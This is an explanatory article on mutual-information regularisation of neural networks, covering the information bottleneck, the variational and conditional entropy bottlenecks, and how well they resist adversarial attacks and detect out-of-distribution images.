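# Mutual-information regularisation of neural networks and its use for detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

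## Mutual information, and the two kinds of input that mislead a network

Mutual-information regularisation is a family of methods for training neural networks. An image classifier takes an input X, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, computes an internal representation Z of it, and uses Z to predict the label Y. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions but does not directly limit how much incidental detail about the picture remains in Z. Mutual-information regularisation adds a penalty for that detail, measured in units of information.

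One purpose of penalising mutual information is to make networks harder to fool. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) reported that image classifiers trained with such a penalty resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary classifiers did. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. The other purpose is to detect misleading inputs, by computing the penalised quantity for each new input and flagging the input if the value is unusual. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) proposed that networks are easily fooled and poor at detecting such inputs for the same reason, which is that they retain too much information about their training data. If so, a single change to the training objective should help with both problems.

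### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that is equally likely to be any of the ten digits has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

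The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads. Then D(Q‖P) is 1 bit, while D(P‖Q) is infinite, because P lands tails half the time and tails is impossible under Q.

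Mutual information is the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains for someone who has seen Z:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Mutual information also equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Z and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is never negative, is zero only when X and Z are independent, and is symmetric, so knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X by as much as knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z.

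Suppose a channel transmits one fair bit and flips it 10% of the time. Before the bit arrives, the receiver's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, the receiver is 90% sure of the bit's value, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9), or 0.47 bits. The channel therefore carries 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate loses nearly half the information because the receiver can't tell which bits flipped.

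Continuous signals work similarly. Let X be Gaussian with variance 3, and let the channel add independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3. The mutual information between X and the channel's output is then ½ log₂ (1 + 3) = 1 bit. At a ratio of 15 it is 2 bits, and at a ratio of a million it is about 10. The information grows without limit as the noise variance approaches zero, which causes a problem for neural networks discussed later.

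Much of this field relies on the data processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X, and W depends on X only through Z, then I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z). Later processing can lose information about X but cannot create it. Two of the 10% channels in a row flip the bit 18% of the time, which leaves 0.32 of the original 0.53 bits. Some channels always lose at least a fixed fraction of the information. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a channel that flips bits with probability δ passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information, or 64% here.

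### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The information bottleneck, the training aim behind most of this work, is to make

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

as large as possible. The representation should be informative about the label and otherwise uninformative about the input. The weight β is the compression strength, and a larger β means more compression. Some papers attach β to the label term instead, which reverses its meaning, as Alemi and colleagues warn in a footnote.

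The penalty here falls on I(X;Z), the information between the input and an internal layer. A training aim can also act on I(X;Ŷ), the information between the input and the network's output Ŷ, or on I(Y;Ŷ), the information between the true label and the output. Since the output depends on the input only through the representation, the data processing inequality puts them in order:

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z).

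These quantities can differ widely. For a classifier of ten equally common digits that is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, I(Y;Ŷ) is about 2.54 bits. If the network always gives the same answer to the same picture, I(X;Ŷ) is the full 3.32 bits, because the input determines the output even when the output is wrong. I(X;Z) may be thousands of bits. So a result about one of these quantities doesn't carry over to another without an argument.

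A good classifier should keep I(Y;Ŷ) high, but computing it requires the true labels, so it can't serve as a warning signal on new data. I(X;Ŷ) falls when predictions become less confident. If Ŷ is a class drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, I(X;Ŷ) is the entropy of the overall class frequencies minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The "confidence penalty", one of the methods that Alemi and colleagues compared with their own, penalises predictions with low entropy. If the overall class frequencies are held fixed, this amounts to penalising I(X;Ŷ), but it doesn't limit what the inner layers retain.

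Fischer proposed another variant that penalises only the part of I(X;Z) that the label does not account for, written I(X;Z|Y). When Z depends on the label only through the input, this equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

### Why a network without noise has no useful I(X;Z)

Most neural networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is then usually infinite. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains this using entropy. Given the input, the representation is a single point, which has entropy minus infinity on a continuous scale. Subtracting that from any finite entropy gives plus infinity.

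*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives a proof that avoids subtracting infinities. It uses a more general definition of mutual information, which divides the ranges of X and Z into finitely many cells, computes the ordinary mutual information between the cells, and takes the limit as the divisions become finer. If Z is a function of X, the input determines which cell the representation falls in. When a region of Z's range is divided into n equally probable cells, the information therefore grows like log n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the mutual information is infinite.

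Some deterministic functions carry only finite information about their input. *GILBO* (2018) points out that this can happen when a function merges many inputs into one output. The sign of a number between −1 and 1 carries 1 bit about the number if both signs are equally likely. The paper also ties infinite information to invertible functions, but some non-invertible functions carry infinite information too. The absolute value, for instance, merges every number with its negative but still carries infinite information because its output is continuous. The sign function carries finite information because it has only a few possible outputs. A predicted class also has only a few possible values, so I(X;Ŷ) is finite even in a deterministic network, provided that Ŷ means the class and not the vector of probabilities behind it.

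Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the mutual information finite, but the limit is too high to be of much use. *GILBO* gives an upper limit of 26 bits per dimension for 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1. For an input with 784 dimensions, the size of a small digit image, that is about 20,000 bits, compared with the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit.

Treating the inputs as a finite list does not help either. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) considered a data set of 4,096 equally likely inputs in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. With smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, almost every choice of weights gives each input its own representation. I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training, and penalising it has no effect on the weights.

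In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that small networks first fit their data and then compress it, with I(X;Z) falling over a long second phase of training. They estimated the information by sorting each neuron's output into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues later pointed out that the true value in such networks cannot fall, and that the estimate depends on the width of the bins. The estimate fell because representations of inputs from the same class cluster more tightly during training until they share a bin. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this work, describes an extreme case: if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, nearly all the data lands in one bin and the estimate drops to about zero. The warning also appears in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*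 (2026).

The usual remedy is to add noise, such as Gaussian noise, to the network's representation. Two inputs whose codes lie close together then become hard to tell apart, and I(X;Z) becomes finite and can change during training. Goldfeld and colleagues show the effect with a single neuron that receives one of four inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If the noise is small compared with the gaps between the four outputs, the neuron carries close to 2 bits. If the three outputs of the same class merge, only the class can be recovered from the output, and the information falls to 0.81 bits.

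Modest noise reduces accuracy only slightly. In the same paper, convolutional networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits made 50 validation errors on average without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1. At 0.2 they made 86 errors, and at 0.5 about 2,200. Estimating the information is harder, because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension of the representation. For one experiment, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, but the researchers used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

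Alemi and colleagues build the noise into the network. For each input, their encoder computes the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over codes, then draws Z from it. They penalise an easily calculated upper bound on I(X;Z) instead of estimating I(X;Z) itself. But when they let β go to zero, training shrank the spread towards zero and the network became nearly deterministic again.

Another option is to replace mutual information with a different measure. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure the share of the variance in a layer's input that a simple decoder can recover from the layer's output. In seven of the nine image networks tested, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel. In simple cases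 where the mutual information is known, the measure ranked layers much as mutual information does when the decoder was the best possible (a rank correlation of 0.97), and less faithfully when it was not. It also gives extra weight to the directions in which the input varies most. It is a reasonable substitute for mutual information when comparing layers, but its values aren't in bits, and the theorems about mutual information don't apply to them.

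### From an average to a single input

Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution of inputs. A detector has one input in front of it. The link between them is another way of writing the definition:

I(X;Z) = the average over inputs x of D(p(z|x)‖p(z)).

Here p(z|x) is the distribution of codes for the input x, and p(z) is the distribution of codes over all the data. An input's contribution to the mutual information is large when its codes fall where p(z) is low.

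In the Gaussian channel from earlier, inputs contribute 1 bit on average, but the contributions vary widely. An input of 0, in the middle of the data, contributes 0.46 bits. An input of 6, about three and a half standard deviations out, contributes 6.95 bits, and an input of 10 contributes 18.5. A rule that flags anything above 5 bits, for example, would catch both distant inputs and rarely flag normal ones. It would miss any strange input that landed near the middle, and strange inputs to a deep network are not guaranteed to land far out.

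In practice p(z) is hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed reference distribution r(z). The divergence D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) is the rate of the input x. Its average over the data equals I(X;Z) plus the divergence D(p(z)‖r(z)), so it is at least I(X;Z). The rate requires no label, and the network already computes it for every training image as part of the penalty, so reusing it as a warning signal takes little extra computation. A deterministic network with continuous codes has no comparable signal, because the rate would be infinite for every input.

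### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an input that the network classifies correctly and changes it slightly so that the network misclassifies it. There are two standard limits on the size of the change. An l∞ limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. An l2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a 784-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 reaches an l∞ limit of 0.1 and has an l2 length of 2.8. An l2 limit of 2.8 would also let the attacker turn seven pixels from black to white, which the l∞ limit of 0.1 would not allow. Results under different limits are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same images.

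The cheapest attacks use the network's own gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight of size 0.05. The attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 3.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.14. This is why a network can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change that looks no worse to a person.

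A one-step attack works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever the total change to the input exceeds the limit, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. It often starts from a random point within the limit, and a thorough attacker tries several starting points. PGD may well fool a network that resists the one-step attack.

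Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little without the attack and the limit. It is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed. Misleading gradients, known as gradient obfuscation, make a network look more robust than it is. Noise inside the network can cause this, and networks with information penalties typically rely on noise.

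Alemi and colleagues reason that an information penalty should help because a small, idiosyncratic change to the input has trouble getting through a noisy, narrow code. Fischer argues that compression should shrink the features that matter little for the label, so that an attacker has to change them much more to confuse the network, perhaps more than the limit allows. Fischer rightly presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, because the mathematics does not guarantee it. Mutual information is an average that does not depend on distances between inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case within a limited distance. For example, the sign function retains only one bit about its input, and an arbitrarily small change near zero flips that bit.

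### Inputs from somewhere else

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, mislead a network without any attacker. For a network trained on handwritten digits, handwritten letters are near OOD inputs because they resemble digits, and photographs of animals are far OOD inputs. A standard classifier has no option to reject an input, so it divides its probability among the ten digits and may assign nearly all of it to one.

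The right response to each kind of input also differs. An adversarial picture of a 3 is still a 3, and a robust network would classify it as one. A photograph of a dog has no correct digit, so a system can only usefully flag it. Fischer asks for both abilities with no loss of accuracy on normal data, and notes that some plausible warning signals work badly. Even generative models, which learn to assign probabilities to the inputs themselves, can rate a different data set as more likely than the one they were trained on.

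### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score, such as the rate, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of suspicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. People often choose the threshold by fixing the false positive rate on normal data.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of suspicious inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, and it summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random suspicious input scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four suspicious ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The suspicious input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A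 threshold of 3.5 catches all four suspicious inputs but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 6.5 raises no false alarms but misses two suspicious inputs.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice if suspicious inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is suspicious, then 100,000 inputs include 100 suspicious ones. A detector that catches 95% of these and flags 5% of normal inputs raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

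Papers also differ in which inputs they call "positives". Here the positives are the suspicious inputs, but some papers use the term for normal inputs, so the same error rates describe different errors. A detector that flags 5% of normal inputs and 60% of suspicious ones has a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 60%. If normal inputs are the positives, the same detector has a true positive rate of 95% (the normal inputs it lets through) and a false positive rate of 40% (the suspicious inputs it misses). AUROC stays the same if the direction of the score is also reversed; otherwise, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

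## The variational information bottleneck on handwritten digits

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) is a method for training neural networks on an objective introduced in *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999). That paper was about lossy compression, where the usual theory requires someone to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is. This is difficult for speech because nobody knows exactly which features of the sound matter to a listener. The paper instead lets a second variable, such as a transcript of the words, define what matters. A good code for the sound then keeps whatever helps to predict the transcript and drops everything else.

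They minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), with β on the label term, so their β is the reciprocal of the compression strength. With β converted to mean compression strength, the best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) / β).

The encoder tends to map an input to codes whose label predictions resemble the input's own, and a smaller β requires a closer match. The right-hand side depends on the encoder through p(z) and p(y|z), so Tishby and colleagues compute the solution by updating each distribution in turn until all are consistent with one another.

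That procedure needs a table of probabilities covering every possible input, which is infeasible for images. Alemi and colleagues point out that the mutual information is easy to compute when the variables are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian. Digit images and their labels fit neither case, so the researchers optimise a bound on the objective instead.

### Deriving the loss

The designer controls only one part of the objective, the encoder p(z|x). Given an encoder, the data determine p(z) and the best possible prediction of the label from a code, p(y|z). Both are hard to compute, so VIB replaces p(y|z) with a second network, the decoder q(y|z), and p(z) with the reference distribution r(z).

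Take the label term first. I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y|Z) is the average of −log p(y|z). Putting the decoder in place of p(y|z) gives

average of −log q(y|z) = H(Y|Z) + average of D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)).

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for classifiers. The divergence on the right is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z), and therefore

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

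H(Y) depends only on the labels, so it does not affect training. If the ten digits are equally common and the cross-entropy is 0.05 nats, the code carries at least 2.30 − 0.05 = 2.25 nats about the label.

For the input term, start from I(X;Z) as the average of log [p(z|x)/p(z)] and bring in the reference distribution:

log [p(z|x)/r(z)] = log [p(z|x)/p(z)] + log [p(z)/r(z)].

Now average over images and their codes. The left-hand side becomes the average rate, and the first term on the right becomes I(X;Z). The last term involves only z, so its average is the divergence between the true and the reference code distributions:

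average rate = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z).

The bound is exact when the reference distribution r(z) matches p(z), the overall distribution of the codes. A high average rate may mean that the codes carry a lot of information about the images, or only that p(z) differs from r(z). A low rate is easier to interpret, because codes with an average rate of 3 bits carry at most 3 bits of information about the images. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) uses the same identity and reduces the gap between the average rate and the information by fitting the mean and variance of the reference distribution to the codes.

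Combining the two bounds gives the VIB loss, which training minimises on average over the images:

loss = cross-entropy + β × rate.

At β = 0.001, an extra nat of rate improves the objective only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.001 nats. At β = 1 or above, no encoding can do better than a network that ignores its input. Such a network scores zero, and the bottleneck objective cannot exceed zero because I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Z) by the data processing inequality.

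### The Gaussian encoder and the formula for the rate

The encoder's Gaussian distribution has K independent dimensions, so for each image the encoder outputs K means and K standard deviations. The reference r(z) is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

With these choices the rate has a closed form. In one dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of p(z|x)/r(z) is

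½z² − ½((z − μ)/σ)² − ln σ.

The average of z² is μ² + σ², and the average of ((z − μ)/σ)² is 1. So

rate = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is ½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. The distance of the mean from zero contributes 2 nats, and the narrow spread contributes 0.32. The rate of an image is the sum of these terms over all K dimensions.

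A dimension has zero rate only if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation σ is 1. If that holds for every image, the dimension is pure noise. To make a dimension useful, the encoder has to move the mean or reduce σ, and both raise the rate. The rate grows without limit as σ approaches zero, but slowly, since halving an already small σ adds only about 0.69 nats.

The term "rate" comes from data compression. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) describe the rate as the number of extra bits needed to transmit samples from the encoder using a code designed for the reference distribution. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018) treats each image's rate as a measure of uncertainty, which is the basis for using it to detect unfamiliar inputs.

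### Training through the noise

Training a network requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, but a random draw in the middle of the network seems to block it. If a program returns a random z, there is no obvious way to calculate how z would have changed if μ had been slightly larger.

The reparameterisation trick, which Alemi and colleagues took from earlier work by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, is to draw the randomness separately. The program draws ε from a standard Gaussian and computes

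z = μ + σε.

The code has the same distribution as before, but for a given ε it is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = −1.2, then z = 1.4. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.012. Gradients can therefore pass from the decoder back to the encoder. One draw of ε per image gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is correct on average.

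Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the means and standard deviations for a batch of 100 images.
2. The program draws ε for each image and computes the code z.
3. The decoder predicts the label from z, which gives the cross-entropy.
4. The closed formula gives the rate.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the cross-entropy plus β times the rate.

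Alemi and colleagues repeated this for 200 passes through the training data. They started the standard deviations at about 0.007. If the means start near zero, the formula gives an initial rate of about 4.5 nats per dimension, or roughly 1,150 nats for a 256-dimensional code. Early in training, much of the penalty's effect is to widen these very narrow distributions.

### Results on normal digits

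The main experiments used MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and a code of 256 dimensions. The decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The baseline was an ordinary network with two hidden layers of the same size. Neither network used the arrangement of the pixels, so shuffling every image's pixels in the same way would have made no difference.

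Alemi and colleagues compared VIB with three other ways of preventing overfitting: the confidence penalty, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and label smoothing (which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong labels). Gabriel Pereyra and colleagues had already published results for all three on the same task.

| Method | Test error, Alemi and colleagues | Test error published by Pereyra and colleagues |
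|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

VIB misclassified 25 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the baseline, but only four fewer than the best published result for the confidence penalty. The final networks were trained on all 60,000 training images, including those usually held out for validation, so the test set may have influenced the choice of β. Alemi and colleagues claim only that VIB is a decent regulariser, which these results support.

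Alemi and colleagues varied β from about 10⁻⁹ to 10 and measured how the error changed. When β was very small, the standard deviations shrank towards zero and the network overfitted. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the average rate was between 10 and 100 bits. Above about 0.01 the error rose steeply. They explain that the code then carried less than 3.32 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart.

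Even the best networks therefore had a rate several times higher than the label requires. Some of the excess may come from the mismatch between p(z) and r(z).

To see what the encoder was doing, they also trained networks with a two-dimensional code and plotted each test image as an ellipse. As β rose, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them, until the classes overlapped. Averaged over 12 draws of the code, the error was 3.18% at β = 0.001, 3.44% at β = 0.1 and 33.82% at β = 1. With a single draw, the error at β = 1 was 62.81%.

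The two-dimensional network still worked at β = 0.1, even though the larger one had already broken down. A 256-dimensional code could use two of its dimensions in much the same way and leave the rest as pure noise without increasing the rate. The steep rise in error above β = 0.01 therefore looks more like a failure of training than a property of the objective. In a more recent study, Tavakoli and Bose trained VIB networks at eight compression strengths on four image data sets, including MNIST, and these networks also collapsed when compression was strong. Their average accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 65.6% for a method that first trains an ordinary classifier, freezes it and then learns only how to compress its output.

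### Why compression might stop an attack

Alemi and colleagues give several reasons for expecting VIB networks to resist adversarial examples, and the reasons differ a good deal in strength.

Intuitively, noise in the code should hide small changes to the image. If an attack shifts the mean of a Gaussian code with standard deviation σ by δ, the KL divergence between the old and new code distributions is δ²/(2σ²), so a wider distribution hides the same shift better. For a shift of 0.1, the divergence is 0.02 nats when σ is 0.5 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01.

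But the attacker changes pixels, and the loss does not directly limit how far a small change in the pixels can shift the encoder's mean, because it depends on the encoder's output only at the training images. In the original experiments, Alemi and colleagues also removed the noise at test time by setting every σ to zero, and saw no noticeable change in the results. This suggests that the noise itself was not blocking the attacks, although training with noise might still have produced a more robust encoder. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, repeated the MNIST experiment and did find a difference between results with and without noise at test time.

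Another reason is that VIB finds a code that ignores as many details of the image as possible, which leaves an attacker fewer details to exploit. This is also an intuition, but part of it has a proof. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites a result by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto about nuisances, which affect the image but not the label, such as pen thickness. If the code keeps all the information about the label, its information about a nuisance is at most I(X;Z), so compression limits how much irrelevant detail the code can hold.

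The limit on information does not provably make the network robust, because it applies only to an average over normal images. It is also loose at the compression strengths that worked best. A 10-bit code has room for the 3.32 bits that identify the digit and more than 6 bits of other detail, while a single bit is enough to switch between two digits.

### Attacks on the digit classifiers

The experiments attacked the first 1,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, using ε between 0.35 and 0.5, and with an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The second attack optimises the pixels to find a change with a small l2 norm that alters the prediction. Its untargeted version succeeds if the network predicts any wrong label, while the harder targeted version must produce a particular wrong label. The networks averaged their predictions over 12 draws of the code to give the attacker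 a consistent gradient. Every network classified more than 98.4% of the unmodified test images correctly.

Under the fast gradient sign method, the baseline's accuracy was about 5% at ε = 0.35 and about 1% at ε = 0.5. A network trained with dropout did better, at about 16% and 5%. VIB networks did better still, and their advantage generally grew with β. Alemi and colleagues plot this advantage as a ratio of accuracies, which makes it look larger than it is. For example, 10% accuracy against a baseline of 1% would appear as a tenfold improvement.

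The best value of β is uncertain. According to Korshunova and colleagues, the original results under this attack peaked at β = 0.1, whereas theirs peaked at 0.01. In the original curves for normal digits, the error rises steeply well before 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy above 98.4% for every network under attack.

The contrast was sharper under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The baseline and dropout networks scored 0% accuracy against both versions of the attack, while VIB networks were significantly more accurate over a fairly broad range of β. In a smaller test, Alemi and colleagues tried to make networks classify the first ten zeros in the test set as ones. They chose these digits because they look so different. With a reasonably large β, the attack often did not succeed within its allotted number of steps. When it succeeded, it needed larger changes concentrated in fewer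 pixels.

Alemi and colleagues found that VIB networks were surprisingly robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack even as β approached zero. Results at β = 10⁻¹¹ were indistinguishable from those at β = 0, where there is no information penalty, so something other than the penalty protected those networks. This counts against compression as the explanation for VIB's robustness.

Alemi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument in this case. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues had already proved that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. An appendix to the VIB paper uses a second-order approximation to show that averaging a softmax over Gaussian noise adds a roughly quadratic term to the classifier.

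One weakness of the argument is that the extra term is proportional to the variance of the code, which Alemi and colleagues observed shrinks towards zero as β does. The quadratic term should therefore fade in exactly the case it is supposed to explain. A greater capacity for robustness also doesn't guarantee that training will find a robust classifier. Gradient obfuscation would also explain the pattern, and Korshunova and colleagues later drove the accuracy of VIB networks on MNIST to zero by restarting PGD from many random points.

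### The ImageNet test

Alemi and colleagues also tried VIB on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the second-to-last layer of Inception ResNet V2, an existing classifier with an accuracy of 80.4%, to turn each photograph into 1,536 numbers. They then trained a VIB network with a 1,024-dimensional code to classify the photographs from those numbers, applying the penalty only to this network. The deterministic baseline had the same design without the noise or the penalty.

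With β = 0.01, the VIB network reached 80.12% accuracy at a rate of about 45 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes about 10 bits. With β = 0, the rate was over 10,000 bits and the accuracy was lower, at 78.87%. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a network can discard most of the information about its input without losing accuracy.

The attack was a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack with "soccer ball" as the target label. It started from 30 photographs that the VIB network classified correctly, and from similar sets for the other two networks.

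| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Attacks that produced "soccer ball" | Average l2 length of the change | Average largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic baseline | 78.75% | 100% | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| Original Inception ResNet V2 | 80.4% | 100% | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | 56.7% | 43.27 | 0.92 |

Alemi and colleagues report that VIB resisted 13 of the 30 attacks (43.3%). With so few images, the true share could plausibly be from about 27% to 61%. The changes needed for an attack to succeed were also about three times as long as for the original network and nearly seven times as long as for the baseline, and they were visible in many of the photographs.

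But "resisted" here means only that the attack failed to produce the label "soccer ball". All 30 attacks changed the VIB network's prediction to a wrong label, so its robust accuracy on those photographs was zero.

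## The conditional entropy bottleneck, and the test that overturned its robustness claims

The VIB penalty applies to all the information the code carries about the image, including the 3.32 bits that identify the digit. The decoder needs those bits, so the loss both rewards and penalises them. Fischer designed the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) to avoid this conflict by penalising only the information that the label does not account for. CEB networks at first seemed to resist attacks better than networks trained specifically to resist them. A re-test in 2021 showed that the attacks had been too weak.

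### The minimum necessary information

Fischer starts from a criterion for how much a code should hold. The code should carry all the information that the image has about the label, so I(Y;Z) must be at least I(X;Y). It should carry nothing more about the image, so I(X;Z) must be at most I(X;Y). By the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed either of the other two quantities, so all three must be equal:

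I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z).

Fischer calls this the minimum necessary information. For ten equally common classes it is 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats. The best VIB networks on handwritten digits had average rates between 10 and 100 bits, so they may have kept far more than the minimum.

A code can meet the criterion only if the image determines the label. If X is a fair bit and Y is the result of sending it through the earlier channel with 10% errors, I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits, but a code with 0.53 bits about X has at most 64% of that, or 0.34 bits, about Y. Image data sets normally give each image a single label, and Fischer argues that a powerful enough network can then get very close to the criterion.

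A bound that Fischer cites gives a reason to expect compressed networks to do well on new images from the same source. In this bound, the gap between the information measured on N training examples and its true value grows in proportion to 2^I/√N, where I is the measured information in bits. With 60,000 examples, this expression is 0.04 at 3.32 bits and 4.2 at 10 bits. But the bound doesn't cover images that an attacker has altered.

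### Deriving the CEB loss

The quantity that CEB penalises, I(X;Z|Y), is zero at the minimum necessary information and positive when the code holds anything extra. CEB makes

I(Z;Y) − e^(−ρ) I(X;Z|Y)

as large as possible. A lower ρ means more compression. Substituting I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) for I(X;Z|Y) and dividing by 1 + e^(−ρ) gives the ordinary bottleneck objective, with compression strength

β = 1/(1 + e^ρ).

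A ρ of 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.007, a ρ of 2 to 0.12, and a ρ of 0 to 0.5. The two objectives therefore have the same solutions, and CEB differs from VIB only in how a network approximates the objectives.

If every image has one label, a perfect encoder would reach the same point at any ρ, because it could keep all the information about the label and nothing else about the image. Real encoders don't achieve this, so ρ determines whether they lose label information or keep unnecessary detail.

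VIB compares each image's code distribution with a single reference r(z). CEB instead learns a separate reference for each class, q(z|y), and compares the image's code distribution with the one for its own class. Averaging over images and their codes gives

average of log [p(z|x)/q(z|y)] = I(X;Z|Y) + average of D(p(z|y)‖q(z|y)) ≥ I(X;Z|Y).

Fischer calls the left-hand side the residual information. The loss is then

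loss = cross-entropy + e^(−ρ) × residual information.

The residual information is easier to interpret than the rate. A residual of 3 nats means the code holds at most 3 nats beyond what the label accounts for, whereas a rate of 3 nats may be mostly information about the label.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, used a simple version in which every code distribution has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The encoder outputs only the mean f(x), and each class has a learned mean μ_y. The residual information of an image is then

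½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² nats,

so the penalty draws each image's code towards the average code of its class. To convert an existing classifier, they removed its final layer, added Gaussian noise to the output of the layer before, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. At test time they switched the noise off.

Suppose the code has one dimension and two equally common classes have means of 5 and −5. An image with a code mean of exactly 5 has a CEB penalty of zero. Under VIB with a standard Gaussian reference, the same image has a rate of 12.5 nats. The best possible single reference, a mixture of the two classes, would still give a rate of 0.69 nats, which is the information in the label.

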